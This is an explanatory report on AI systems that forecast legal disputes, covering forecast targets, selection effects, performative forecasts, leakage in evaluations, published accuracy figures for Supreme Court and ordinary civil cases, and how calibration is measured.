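# AI forecasts of legal disputes: accuracy, calibration, and what happens when the forecast changes the outcome

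## What does it mean to forecast a dispute?

A legal forecast is an estimate of how a dispute will end or who would win it. Lawyers have always made such estimates for their clients, mostly from experience. Computer programs now make them too, usually as a probability, such as a 70% chance that the claimant wins. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built from 102,721 American civil cases. A language model answers a fixed list of questions about each document in a case, a search finds the most similar earlier cases, and a second model turns the results into probabilities of a win, a loss and a settlement. A settlement is an agreement that ends a dispute without a judgment, usually for a payment. A judgment is a decision by a court or tribunal, including a panel of arbitrators, who are private judges the parties can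 agree to use instead of a court.

The idea that lawyers make forecasts is much older than the software. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that by "the law" he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact" and nothing grander. He argued that people pay lawyers because courts can call on the power of the state, and people want to know when that power might be used against them. Holmes asked his audience to look at law as a "bad man" would, someone indifferent to morals who only wants to stay out of jail and keep his money. Lawyers base their prophecies on published reports of past decisions, which they read to learn which facts affect a court's decision. In Holmes's example, a lawyer doesn't mention that his client wore a white hat when he signed a contract, because the court will act the same way whatever the client wore.

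Holmes's view describes well what someone in the middle of a dispute needs to find out, but it has always been challenged as a theory of what law is. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) recounts the objection of the philosopher H. L. A. Hart and others that people who accept a rule also use it to guide their own conduct. Another objection is that a judge cannot decide a case by predicting her own ruling.

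### One claim, from letter to appeal

Suppose a bakery loses its kitchen in a fire, and the owner claims $100,000 from the electrical contractor who wired the new oven. The contractor is from a neighbouring state.

The owner's lawyer starts with a demand letter, which sets out the claim and asks for payment. By then the owner has already forecast that the claim is worth pursuing, and the lawyer, whose fee may be a share of whatever the bakery recovers, has forecast that it is worth taking on. The contractor passes the letter to its liability insurer, which must set a reserve, the money it puts aside for what it expects to pay. To do that, the insurer has to estimate how much the claim might cost as well as who will win.

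Suppose the contractor refuses to pay and the bakery files a complaint, which makes it the plaintiff. A federal court can hear the case because the parties live in different states and the sum exceeds $75,000, the threshold for such disputes according to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists. The contractor generally has 21 days to answer. It can also move to dismiss, for instance by arguing that the complaint describes nothing the law recognises as a wrong. If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, a stage called discovery. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because no factual dispute requires one. At this point the parties need narrower forecasts, such as whether the judge will grant the motion and what the claim is worth if she does not.

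By now the bakery may be short of money, and a litigation funder may step in. Funders provide capital for a lawsuit in exchange for a share of the potential proceeds, according to a report on patent cases by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A $100,000 claim would be small for most of them. Their business is choosing cases, and almost every funder the GAO interviewed backs fewer than 5% of the patent cases it investigates, according to IPWatchdog's *GAO Report on Third-Party Funding in Patent Cases* (2024).

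Settlement talks can take place at any point, even while a jury is deliberating, and judges encourage them. Their outcome depends on the parties' expectations of success at trial, their likely costs and their attitudes to risk, according to *How Litigation Funders Have Improved the Quality of Settlements in America* (2020). If the owner puts the chance of winning the full $100,000 at 60% and expects to spend another $15,000 getting there, going on to judgment is worth about $45,000 to the bakery, and an owner who dislikes risk would accept less. At a 40% chance, it is worth $25,000. The insurer does a similar calculation but adds its own costs to what it expects to pay. A plaintiff who will owe money to a litigation funder may hold out for an offer large enough to cover the debt, a drawback that the GAO reported in 2022.

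If the talks fail, a judge or jury decides. The bakery has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true, the standard of proof that U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* gives for civil claims. A 60% chance of winning is different from a 60% chance that the bakery's account is true. If every judge and juror thought the account 60% likely to be true, the bakery would win every time.

The side that loses a trial can ask a court of appeals to review the case, as another U.S. Courts guide explains. The appeal needs a new forecast because it usually depends on whether the trial court made a legal error, so the trial forecast is of limited help. Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal dismissed 47% of the appeals that reached a final hearing in 2025/26, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

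Of the 407,379 civil cases that ended in US federal district courts in the 2025 fiscal year, only 1,681 (0.4%) reached trial, compared with 4.3% in 1990, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. Most of the others ended in a settlement, a dismissal or a ruling based on written filings, so it is hard to say which event a forecast of "the outcome" refers to.

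### Three forecast targets

When the owner asks what the bakery's chances are, a forecaster could be answering any of three questions:

- How will this dispute end, with settlement as one of the possible endings?
- Who would win if a court decided it?
- Who wins among the disputes that courts do in fact decide?

In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes like the bakery's, 70 settle and 30 go to judgment, and claimants win 12 of the 30. Courts would also have found for the claimant in 48 of the 70 that settled, though nobody could observe this.

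| Forecast target | Answer for the 100 disputes |
|---|---|
| How the dispute will end | Settlement 70%, judgment for the claimant 12%, judgment for the defendant 18% |
| Who would win if a court decided it | The claimant, in 60% |
| Who wins among decided disputes | The claimant, in 40% |

A claimant's "chance of winning" is therefore 12%, 60% or 40%, and all three figures are correct. They differ here because the insurers settle strong claims and fight weak ones, so the claims that courts decide are weaker than average. This is a selection effect: decided cases differ from disputes as a whole because parties choose which disputes to settle. The gap would be different if the parties chose differently.

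Confusing these figures costs money. Suppose the insurer offers $40,000. An owner who knows that 60% of such claims would succeed in court values a judgment at $45,000, on the costs assumed earlier, and can reasonably hold out for more. An owner who mistakes the 40% win rate in decided cases for the bakery's own chance values the judgment at $25,000 and accepts. The forecast of how disputes end suits other users, such as a funder who wants to know when money will come in or a court that has to plan its hearings. The win rate among decided disputes is the right figure for somebody who knows only that a judgment is due tomorrow, and it is the easiest of the figures to get from court records.

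Real data show the same problem. In the sample that Lera and colleagues used, 34% of cases ended in settlement, 22% in a win for the plaintiff and 44% in a loss. Plaintiffs thus won 22% of all cases but a third of those without a recorded settlement. No docket can show how many would have won if courts had decided every case. Even the recorded shares are unreliable, because these data count a settlement as a loss for the plaintiff when the docket records it only as a dismissal.

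Tribunals seem to decide only a small share of British employment disputes. *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction* (Steffek, 2026) describes a dataset of 33,158 claims from employment tribunal judgments, of which claimants won 39.5% and lost 48.8%. A worker must normally notify Acas, the public conciliation service, before going to a tribunal. According to Acas' *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales*, 68% of the notifications from the last quarter of 2025 had not led to tribunal claims, and 80% of the tribunal cases that ended in the following quarter did so without a hearing. Multiplying the remaining 32% and 20% suggests that about six in 100 disputes reach a hearing, though the estimate is rough because the two figures cover different cases. The 39.5% win rate describes this small group, so it may not be a good guide for a worker who has just notified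 Acas.

### Accuracy, calibration and base rate

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that turn out to be correct. The system of Lera and colleagues chose among three outcomes and was right for 61% of the test documents. Whether that is good depends on how well a forecaster could do by giving the same answer every time, and always forecasting "settlement" would have been right for 45%. In some settings this baseline is much higher. The Law Gazette reported that courts in England and Wales issued 368,000 civil judgments in one quarter of 2026, and that 94% were default judgments, which claimants typically get because the defendant never responded. Always forecasting a win for the claimant would have been at least 94% accurate for those judgments.

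The lazy forecaster exploits the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in the whole group of cases. British welfare benefit tribunals found for the claimant in 60% of the cases they decided at a hearing between April and June 2026, according to the *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. The base rate depends on the group. It was 67% for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and 45% for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes.

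Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 200 appeals a 70% chance of success, about 140 succeed. Lawyers are often poorly calibrated. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers to name a minimum goal for a case awaiting trial and estimate their chance of reaching it. The lawyers often overestimated their chances, and those with more years in practice did no better, according to UC Irvine's summary, *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*.

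Two forecasters can be equally accurate but differ in calibration. If both are right 61% of the time, but one states 99% confidence in every forecast and the other states 61%, the first is far more dangerous to a client deciding whether to refuse a settlement offer.

Calibration alone is not very useful either. A forecaster who gave every one of those benefit appeals a 60% chance would be calibrated, since 60% succeeded, but would tell no claimant anything specific to her own appeal. A forecaster who said 67% or 45% depending on the benefit would tell her slightly more, but still nothing about her medical evidence. Stiglitz makes the related point that a 50% win rate can come from a set of even contests or from a set in which half the cases were sure winners and half sure losers. Someone who says 50% each time is calibrated in both situations, but in the second a better forecaster could have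 told each party with near certainty whether it would win. Among common measures of forecast quality, the Brier score rewards a forecaster for telling cases apart, but expected calibration error does not.

### When the forecast changes the dispute

All these definitions assume that the forecast does not affect the dispute, but often it does. A performative forecast is one that changes the probability of what it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, so drivers switch to it and it fills up. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any forecast with enough authority would disturb the economy it described. Whether a forecast could still be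 correct after people have reacted to it is a separate question. Such a forecast is called a fixed point.

It matters who sees the forecast. An estimate that stays in a researcher's drawer changes nothing. One that reaches an insurer, a lawyer or a funder can start a loop, which the 100 disputes from earlier illustrate:

1. The forecast changes what the parties do. Insurers start to use a tool that rates claims like the bakery's as strong, and they raise their offers.
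2. Their offers change which disputes courts decide. Ten more of the 100 disputes settle, and eight of those ten are claims that would have won.
3. The record changes. Courts now decide 20 disputes and claimants win four, so the recorded win rate falls from 40% to 20%, although no judge has changed her mind about anything.
4. The next forecast changes. A model that learns from the new record, without a correction for the missing settlements, gives the next bakery a 20% chance.

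The numbers are invented, and the fall could just as easily be a rise if the tool mainly persuaded people with weak claims to give up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same cycle in machine learning generally, where a model's predictions change the environment that generates the data for its next round of training.

The three forecast targets are not equally exposed to this effect. A forecast of how a dispute will end can become performative as soon as a party reads it, because the parties choose whether to settle. A forecast of who would win if a court decided is less exposed. In the example, the ten extra settlements did not change the number of claimants who would have won in court, which was still 60, so the tool distorted the record without making its forecast less accurate. But this kind of forecast also becomes performative once reactions to it affect what happens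 in court. If a low forecast leads the bakery's lawyer or funder to withdraw, the owner may appear alone, with no expert to explain the wiring, and lose a case that a better-prepared claimant would have won.

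## How accurately do AI systems forecast court decisions?

Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to how far a claimant or an insurer should trust an AI forecast. Many come from tests in which the system already had access to part of the answer, and others come from courts where one outcome is so common that always predicting it would be almost as accurate. In more careful tests, AI systems usually beat simple rules like this, but not by much. They predict US Supreme Court decisions about as accurately as a large crowd of human forecasters, and they are right about three times in five in ordinary American lawsuits.

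### Leakage

Suppose the bakery's claim reaches judgment and the judge finds for the owner. Her written judgment will probably mention the loose connection behind the oven. If she had found for the contractor, it might have concentrated on the bakery's staff, who kept resetting a tripped breaker. Judges usually write up the facts once they know how they will rule, and they include the ones that support the ruling. A program that reads this account and names the winner isn't really forecasting, because it is using information that was not available before the decision. Using such information in a test is called leakage.

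Lera and colleagues put leakage first among the weaknesses of earlier research. They write that many studies rely on the judgment itself or on the facts as the court found them, and they cite Medvedeva and McBride's *Legal judgment prediction: If you are going to do it, do it right* (2023) for this criticism. The employment tribunal dataset that Steffek describes carries this risk because it comes from judgments, so any facts a model took from it would be the tribunal's version of events.

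A study of injured workers' claims in North Carolina shows how much the choice of text matters. Manathunga and Doan (2026), in *Predicting Workers' Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models*, asked eight off-the-shelf language models how the state's Industrial Commission would decide disputed claims. The models saw only the issues filed at the start in one version of the test, and the "Findings of Fact", the commission's own account of what happened, in the other. Manathunga and Doan conclude that language models that can take in enough text match or beat specialised text-analysis programs, even without training on such claims. But they take the position of an insurance analyst who wants to know whether denying a claim is wise. That analyst has no findings to read, because the commission writes them only if the insurer denies the claim and the worker disputes the denial, so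 only the version with the filed issues tests the forecast an insurer needs.

Leakage can also come from the way researchers divide their data. They often choose their test cases at random. Stiglitz explains that this is misleading for the Supreme Court because decisions from the same term, the Court's working year, share influences such as the public mood and relations among the justices. A model trained on some of a term's decisions therefore has information about the others. Kaufman and colleagues (2019) predicted 74% of Supreme Court cases correctly with randomly chosen test cases, and this advantage may account for part of that accuracy. The date of a decision can also leak information, because a divided Court may take longer to decide and nobody knows the date when the lawyers argue the case.

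Language models are harder to test because their training text may include news reports of the very decision they are supposed to forecast, and telling them to ignore those reports does not guarantee that they will. The safest tests use decisions made after the model was trained, or forecasts recorded before the decision.

### The Supreme Court before language models

Much of the research concerns the US Supreme Court, which largely picks its own cases. A party that lost in a lower court, known as the petitioner, asks for a review, and the justices mostly agree to hear cases they suspect the lower court got wrong. As a result, always predicting that the petitioner will win is correct nearly 68% of the time, according to *The Judge Variable* (2025). A forecaster of this court is useful only if it is right more often than that.

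In the best-known early test, published in 2004, Ruger, Kim, Martin and Quinn compared a computer model's forecasts with those of legal experts for the term that began in 2002. As Stiglitz recounts, the model used only six facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from, the type of petitioner, and whether the lower court's ruling leaned liberal or conservative. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who forecast only cases in their own fields. All forecasts were made before oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question the lawyers.

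The model got 75% of cases right. The experts got 59% right when the researchers counted each expert's forecasts separately, and 66% when they took the majority view of the experts on each case. The higher figure is still slightly below what predicting that the petitioner will win usually achieves.

The experts did just as well as the model, though, at predicting the votes of individual justices, getting 68% right against the model's 67%. Accuracy on votes can differ from accuracy on case outcomes because some votes matter more than others. A forecaster who predicts a 6–3 reversal gets three votes wrong but the winner right if the court reverses 9–0. Another could get eight of the nine votes right and still name the wrong winner if the missed vote decided a 5–4 case. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, makes the same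 distinction and adds that a rule such as "the petitioner always wins" can pick many winners without explaining much about how the justices behave.

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) built a model that forecast US Supreme Court decisions from 1816 to 2015, learning only from earlier cases each time. It was right for 72% of votes and 70% of cases. The 70% isn't directly comparable with the 68% achieved by always predicting that the petitioner will win today, because the Court had less freedom to choose its cases for much of the period.

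### One term and 56 decisions

Stiglitz studied a much newer kind of system, built on Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta that anyone can download and adapt. Stiglitz trained the model further on the terms from 2010 to 2023, then tested it on the 2024 term, no part of which was in its training data.

For each case, the system uses the lower court's decision, the written arguments and the transcript of the oral argument. Other language models first organise these into a summary that covers the legal stakes and how each justice questioned each side. The trained model then estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse. A computer simulates the vote many times, drawing each justice's vote at random according to these probabilities. The forecast for the case is the share of simulations that end in reversal. The system uses no press commentary, and it makes its final forecast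 when oral argument ends.

The model correctly predicted 74% of votes and 82% of cases. Stiglitz compared it with human forecasts from FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which thousands of lawyers, students and other enthusiasts predict the Court's decisions. Stiglitz also reran the older models on the same term for comparison, using a somewhat simplified version of the 2004 model.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
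|---|---|---|
| Always forecast reversal | 65% | 73% |
| Ruger model, rerun | 68% | 72% |
| Katz model, rerun | 68% | 75% |
| Katz model, using only facts known at oral argument | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Human crowd | 81% | 76% |

The test contained only 56 decisions, so the gap between 82% and 73% is a difference of five correct forecasts. The Court reversed the lower court in 41 of the 56 cases and affirmed its ruling in 15. Always forecasting reversal would have been right 41 times, and the model was right 46 times.

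The five-case difference comes from the few cases in which the model forecast an affirmance. The error rates Stiglitz reports imply that there were only nine and that the model was right in seven. In the other 47 it forecast reversal, as the simple rule does, so it gained seven cases on the rule and lost two. Coin tosses would get at least seven of those nine cases right about 9% of the time. A rough 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy is 70% to 90%, which includes the rule's 73%.

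The model's lead over the human crowd is even smaller. The crowd correctly forecast 42 of 55 cases (76.36%), according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). Stiglitz's breakdown by how the justices divided covers 54 cases, and its percentages work out to 44 correct forecasts for the model and 42 for the crowd. A difference of two cases is far too small to show that a machine has overtaken people at this task, and Stiglitz urges caution about the small sample.

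The crowd's own record shows how much luck and the mix of cases can matter. It got 81% of cases right in the 2021 term and 75% in 2022, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, the Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS OT 2022*. It got 83% in 2023 and 76% in 2024, so the model's 82% would have come second a year earlier. But the crowd had an information advantage, because players can change their forecasts until the Court releases its decision, months after the model has to stop, and can read everything commentators write in the meantime.

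The summaries could also have contained hints of the results, if any of the language models that wrote them were trained on text published after the decisions. Those models may have been newer than Llama 3.1, the model at the centre of the system. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the test term began, so its original training cannot have included the decisions.

The model forecast reversal too often, and it identified only one of the six cases in which the justices unanimously affirmed. When the signals in a case were weak, it seems to have fallen back on the base rate. That is a sensible way to score well, but it serves respondents, the parties defending their wins in the lower court, poorly. Of the 15 respondents who went on to win, eight would have received a forecast of defeat.

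Other errors seem to come from relying too much on the justices' politics. In *Thompson v. United States*, a man appealed against his conviction for making false statements to a bank regulator. The model forecast that Justices Alito and Thomas, both strong conservatives, would vote to uphold the conviction, but they voted to reverse it. The decision was based on the wording of the law, which makes false statements a crime but not misleading ones. Stiglitz suggests that the model had learned the two justices' usual scepticism towards criminal defendants but not their commitment to reading laws literally. The model was right for about 70% of Thomas's votes and 67% of Alito's, compared with 86% for the liberal Justices Sotomayor and Jackson.

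The system also relies heavily on transcripts of oral argument. When Stiglitz trained a version without them, accuracy fell noticeably, especially for Justices Sotomayor and Jackson. A party that wants a forecast before oral argument, when it can still change its strategy, would therefore get a less accurate one.

### General-purpose models

Most lawyers have no specially trained model and would ask a general one. According to Stiglitz, Haim and colleagues (2026) tested several general models on the 2023 term, and the models predicted between 76% and 82% of cases correctly. The best model matched Stiglitz's figure, though in a different term, and was slightly below the crowd's 83%.

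In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case the Court heard and decided on the merits in its 2025 term. All four models came out before that term opened, so their training could not have included the decisions. Some forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' success in predicting individual justices' votes reflected the familiar division between conservatives and liberals and had little to do with the law in each case.

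To see how this can happen, suppose a forecaster reads nothing about any case, always predicts that the six conservative justices will outvote the three liberals, and happens to guess correctly which side the conservatives will take. If three of ten cases split this way and the other seven are unanimous, she gets all 27 votes right in the split cases and 42 of the 63 votes in the unanimous ones. Her total is 69 votes out of 90, or 77%, which is higher than the specially trained model's accuracy in the 2024 term, even though she wrongly forecast a political split in seven of the ten cases.

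Stillwell and Harrington found that the four models systematically forecast too many ideological splits, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court went on to settle on narrow and often technical grounds. Such splits are less common than news coverage might suggest. In the 2024 term, the Court was unanimous in 42% of cases, and all three liberals dissented together in only 15%, according to SCOTUSblog's *Statpack OT24 Final June 27* (2025). News From The States reported that the liberals dissented together in almost a quarter of cases the following term.

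A 6–3 vote in a highly political case does not always follow party lines. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that an emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs (Bomboy, *The Supreme Court in Review*, 2026). The Court has only three liberals, so at least three conservatives must have joined the majority.

This kind of error can matter to someone with money at stake, even when the forecast names the right winner. A company might want to know whether the Court will strike down a regulation entirely or send the case back over a procedural defect. A model that wrongly predicts a broad ideological ruling could mislead the company about what the ruling will do.

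Another test, National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026), guarded against leakage by publishing its forecasts on June 17, while *Chatrie v. United States* was still pending. Police had obtained location data from Google for phones near a bank robbery, and the data helped convict Okello Chatrie. The test gave three commercial products for lawyers, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, the same written arguments and hearing transcript. All three forecast that the Court would reverse the lower court, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2, although 14 of the 15 appeals judges had ruled against Chatrie.

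The Court later decided by 6–3 that obtaining his records was a search under the Constitution, according to Feldman. After the hearing, the Associated Press had reported that the justices seemed inclined to side with the police. The ruling on the search matched the direction of all three forecasts, but none had the right number of votes. This is a good result for the products, but it is only one case, and National Law Review itself warned that a correct forecast would not prove them reliable. *The Economist* has organised a larger test, Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, which invited the public to compete with language models on several cases from the 2025 term.

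### Ordinary lawsuits

The Supreme Court heard 59 cases in its 2025 term, by Bomboy's count. A claim like the bakery's would almost certainly end long before reaching the Court. The most useful test for ordinary litigation is by Lera and colleagues.

The system makes a new forecast for each document in a case. To prevent leakage, Lera and colleagues removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything else filed on or after that document's date. When the system looked up similar cases, or the past results of a judge or law firm, it could use only cases that had ended before the new one began. They trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%, which contained 143,444 documents from 20,545 cases.

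The system's overall accuracy was 61%, as mentioned earlier, against 45% for always forecasting a settlement, but its accuracy varied with the outcome it forecast. It correctly identified 84% of the documents from cases that settled, but only 57% of its settlement forecasts were right. Since 45% of the documents came from cases that settled, these figures imply that it forecast a settlement for about two-thirds of all documents. Its forecasts of a win or a loss were right about 70% of the time.

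The system was most conservative when forecasting wins. Those forecasts were right 77% of the time, but the system identified only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs went on to win. The bakery's owner would have good reason to be encouraged by a forecast of victory, but not to give up without one, because most winning plaintiffs wouldn't have got one either.

The system was much more accurate when it gave one outcome a high probability. Its forecasts of a win with a probability above 90% were right for 97% of documents, and its forecasts of a loss at that level were right for 95%. Only about one document in twenty received such a forecast. Accuracy fell to around 50% for probabilities in the middle of the range.

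These data count some private settlements as losses, so a 95% chance of a "loss" can include some chance that the defendant pays to settle. An owner who dropped her claim because of such a forecast might be giving up money that similar plaintiffs received.

Some of the forecasts are also made late in a case, when more is known about the likely outcome. The system takes account of rulings on motions to dismiss and for summary judgment, whether a defendant has admitted fault, and even whether a settlement is pending. Lawyers would use all of this information, so it isn't leakage. But the 61% is an average over documents from every stage, so the bakery's owner can't use it to judge how accurate a forecast would be on the day her lawyer sends the demand letter. The figure might also be different if each case counted once, because long cases supply more documents and tend to be harder to forecast.

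Accuracy also fell, to 54%, when Lera and colleagues trained the system on some states and tested it on others. A tool that forecasts well in the courts it was trained on may therefore be less accurate elsewhere.

### Which information helped

The system's five most useful inputs were all plaintiffs' win rates in similar past cases. To find those cases, it turns the text of each case so far into a list of 384 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar facts and arguments get similar numbers. It then calculates how often plaintiffs won in the 10, 50 and 1,000 closest earlier cases. Lawyers also compare new claims with old ones, but they have fewer cases to draw on and may remember their wins more vividly.

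The types of parties, the court and the amount claimed came next. The past records of judges and law firms added little. Lera and colleagues point out that this doesn't make judges and lawyers unimportant. A good lawyer's influence may already show in how she presents the facts, and a judge's in the outcomes of similar cases.

The extra information improved overall accuracy only slightly. A simpler version of the model, which used basic facts such as the area of law, the parties, the court and the stage of the case, was right for 58% of documents. Adding the text, the similar cases and the records of judges and firms raised that to 61%, so most of the improvement over the 45% baseline came from the basic facts.

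Predictability varied widely by type of case. Torts, which are claims over wrongs such as negligence, were the most predictable, and disputes over business, property and intellectual property were the least. State cases were more predictable than federal ones, as were cases between individuals compared with those between companies. The bakery's claim is probably for negligence, which makes it easier to predict, but it is in federal court and the defendant is a company.

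In criminal cases, a defendant may care as much about the next hearing as about the final result. Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, trained a model on 2,533 criminal cases from one American city to forecast what would happen at the next hearing, such as the setting of bail or a guilty plea. It predicted 57% of the events correctly, compared with 18% for guesses based on how common each event was. An older type of neural network did about as well, at 59%.

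These figures overstate the model's absolute accuracy. If two things happened at a hearing, the scoring method used the model's top two guesses, although nobody would know in advance how many things would happen. Rosen and Culotta acknowledge that this inflates the result. In testing, they also rotated which cases the model learned from, so it sometimes learned from cases later than the ones it was forecasting.

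### Why more information did not help in hard cases

Lera and colleagues found that the extra information helped mainly where the outcome was already fairly clear. They measured the difficulty of each forecast by its entropy, which shows how widely the model spreads its probability over the three outcomes. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃).

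The entropy of a forecast over three outcomes is zero when the model is certain of one outcome and about 1.10 when it gives each a probability of one third. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of about 0.80.

They then sorted the test documents by entropy into 15 equal groups and compared the full model with the simpler one. In the easiest group, which had the lowest entropy, the models disagreed about only 3% of documents, and the full model was right in 90% of those disagreements. In the hardest group, the models disagreed about 45% of documents, and the simpler model was right slightly more often. The extra information raised accuracy by up to nine percentage points in groups of low or medium difficulty but did not raise it in the hardest.

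Part of this result follows from how the cases were grouped. A case counts as "hard" here if the full model, with all its information, was still unsure of the outcome. Cases that the extra information made clear fall into the easier groups, so it isn't surprising that the information looks useless in the hard ones.

There are at least two possible reasons why so many cases stay uncertain. In some, the law may not settle the answer, so two competent judges could reasonably disagree. In others, the deciding facts may be missing from the court file. The bakery's case could depend on whether the electrician makes a convincing witness, or on an email that the contractor has not yet handed over. Lera and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations with their data.

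The system may also have missed information that was in the file. Its final forecast relies on answers to a fixed list of questions, win rates in similar cases, and numerical representations of the complaint's text, which Lera and colleagues compress from 384 numbers to eight. This process could easily lose a detail that decides the case.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. Most of those questions are not about courts, but the named models in the Supreme Court tests date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores probably understate what current models can do. A current model that read every filing in full might well beat 61% in ordinary lawsuits. If it still made no progress on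 the hardest cases, that would suggest that the filings don't contain the information needed to predict them.

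## How is calibration measured, and how well calibrated are the forecasts?

A client who turns down a settlement because a program gave her a 90% chance of winning needs to know how often such forecasts come true. The probabilities from Stiglitz's Supreme Court model seem roughly right, but the test covers too few cases to show much more. General-purpose language models can assign high confidence to wrong answers to legal questions, and lawyers tend to be overconfident about their own cases. Developers can correct a model's probabilities after training, but the correction can fail when the mix of cases changes.

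### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose ten claims like the bakery's all go to judgment, and a forecaster has given each one a probability that the claimant will win.

| Stated probability | Claims | Claimants who won | Share who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If pᵢ is the probability for claim i, yᵢ is its result and N is the number of claims, then

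Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A 90% forecast adds 0.01 to the sum if the claimant wins and 0.81 if she loses. The squared errors for the ten claims add up to 1.92, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.192. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) uses 0.25 as the benchmark for whether a model does better than guessing.

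The log score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, written here as qᵢ:

Log score = −(1/N) Σ ln qᵢ.

The log score for the ten claims is 0.592, against 0.693 for always saying 50%, and lower is again better. The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If the forecaster had given the claimant who lost a 99% chance of winning instead of 90%, the Brier penalty for that claim would have risen from 0.81 to 0.98, but the log penalty would have doubled from 2.3 to 4.6. At 100% the log penalty is infinite, and so is the average, however good the other forecasts are.

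Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she really believes. To see why this is true of the Brier score, suppose she believes the chance is q but reports p. Her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when p equals q. If she thinks the bakery has a 70% chance, she expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.25 if she reports 90%. This argument assumes that her report doesn't affect who wins.

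### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster can get a good Brier score by being well calibrated, by telling strong claims from weak ones, or just by working in a court where most cases end the same way. When the forecasts fall into groups that share a probability, as they do here, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f).

Here nₖ is the number of claims in group k, pₖ is their stated probability, fₖ is the share that won, and f is the overall win rate (60%).

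- The first part is the calibration error, 0.042 in this example. Most of it comes from the two claims at 60%, which both won.
- The second is resolution, which is 0.09. It measures how far the groups' win rates differ from the overall rate, and the formula subtracts it because a larger difference is better.
- The third is the uncertainty of the outcomes, which is 0.24. It depends only on the base rate, so the forecaster has no influence over it.

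The uncertainty is also the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the base rate, which makes Brier scores from different courts hard to compare. If claimants won exactly 94% of the English civil judgments mentioned earlier, most of them by default, a forecaster who gave every claimant a 94% chance would score about 0.06 without reading any of the files.

The Brier skill score adjusts for this by measuring the improvement over always forecasting the base rate. In the ten-claim example, the skill score is 1 − 0.192/0.24 = 0.20, a 20% improvement. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the skill score to evaluate language models' forecasts on questions from a prediction market.

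Some researchers separately measure how well a model tells cases apart, using a statistic called AUC. In Lera and colleagues' study of civil lawsuits, AUC was 0.81 for plaintiff wins. This means that if you pick one document at random from a case the plaintiff won and another from a case the plaintiff didn't win, there is an 81% chance that the first had the higher forecast of a win. AUC for settlements was 0.74, and guessing would give 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability from a well-calibrated model could make it badly calibrated without changing its AUC. *CALIBER* (2026), on confidence in language models, reports AUC alongside calibration because a model can be well calibrated on average and still fail to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

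### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) leaves resolution out and averages the gaps between stated and observed frequencies:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |pₖ − fₖ|.

The gaps in the example are 15, 40 and 5 percentage points. Their average, weighted by the number of claims, is 16 points, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16.

Real forecasts take many values, so researchers sort them into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share that came true. The choice of bins can change the result a lot. Suppose the ten claims go into only two bins, above and below 50%. The upper bin holds six claims with an average forecast of 80%, five of which (83%) won. The 90% forecasts were too high and the 60% forecasts too low, and these errors nearly cancel when they share a bin. ECE falls from 0.16 to 0.04 although no forecast has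 changed.

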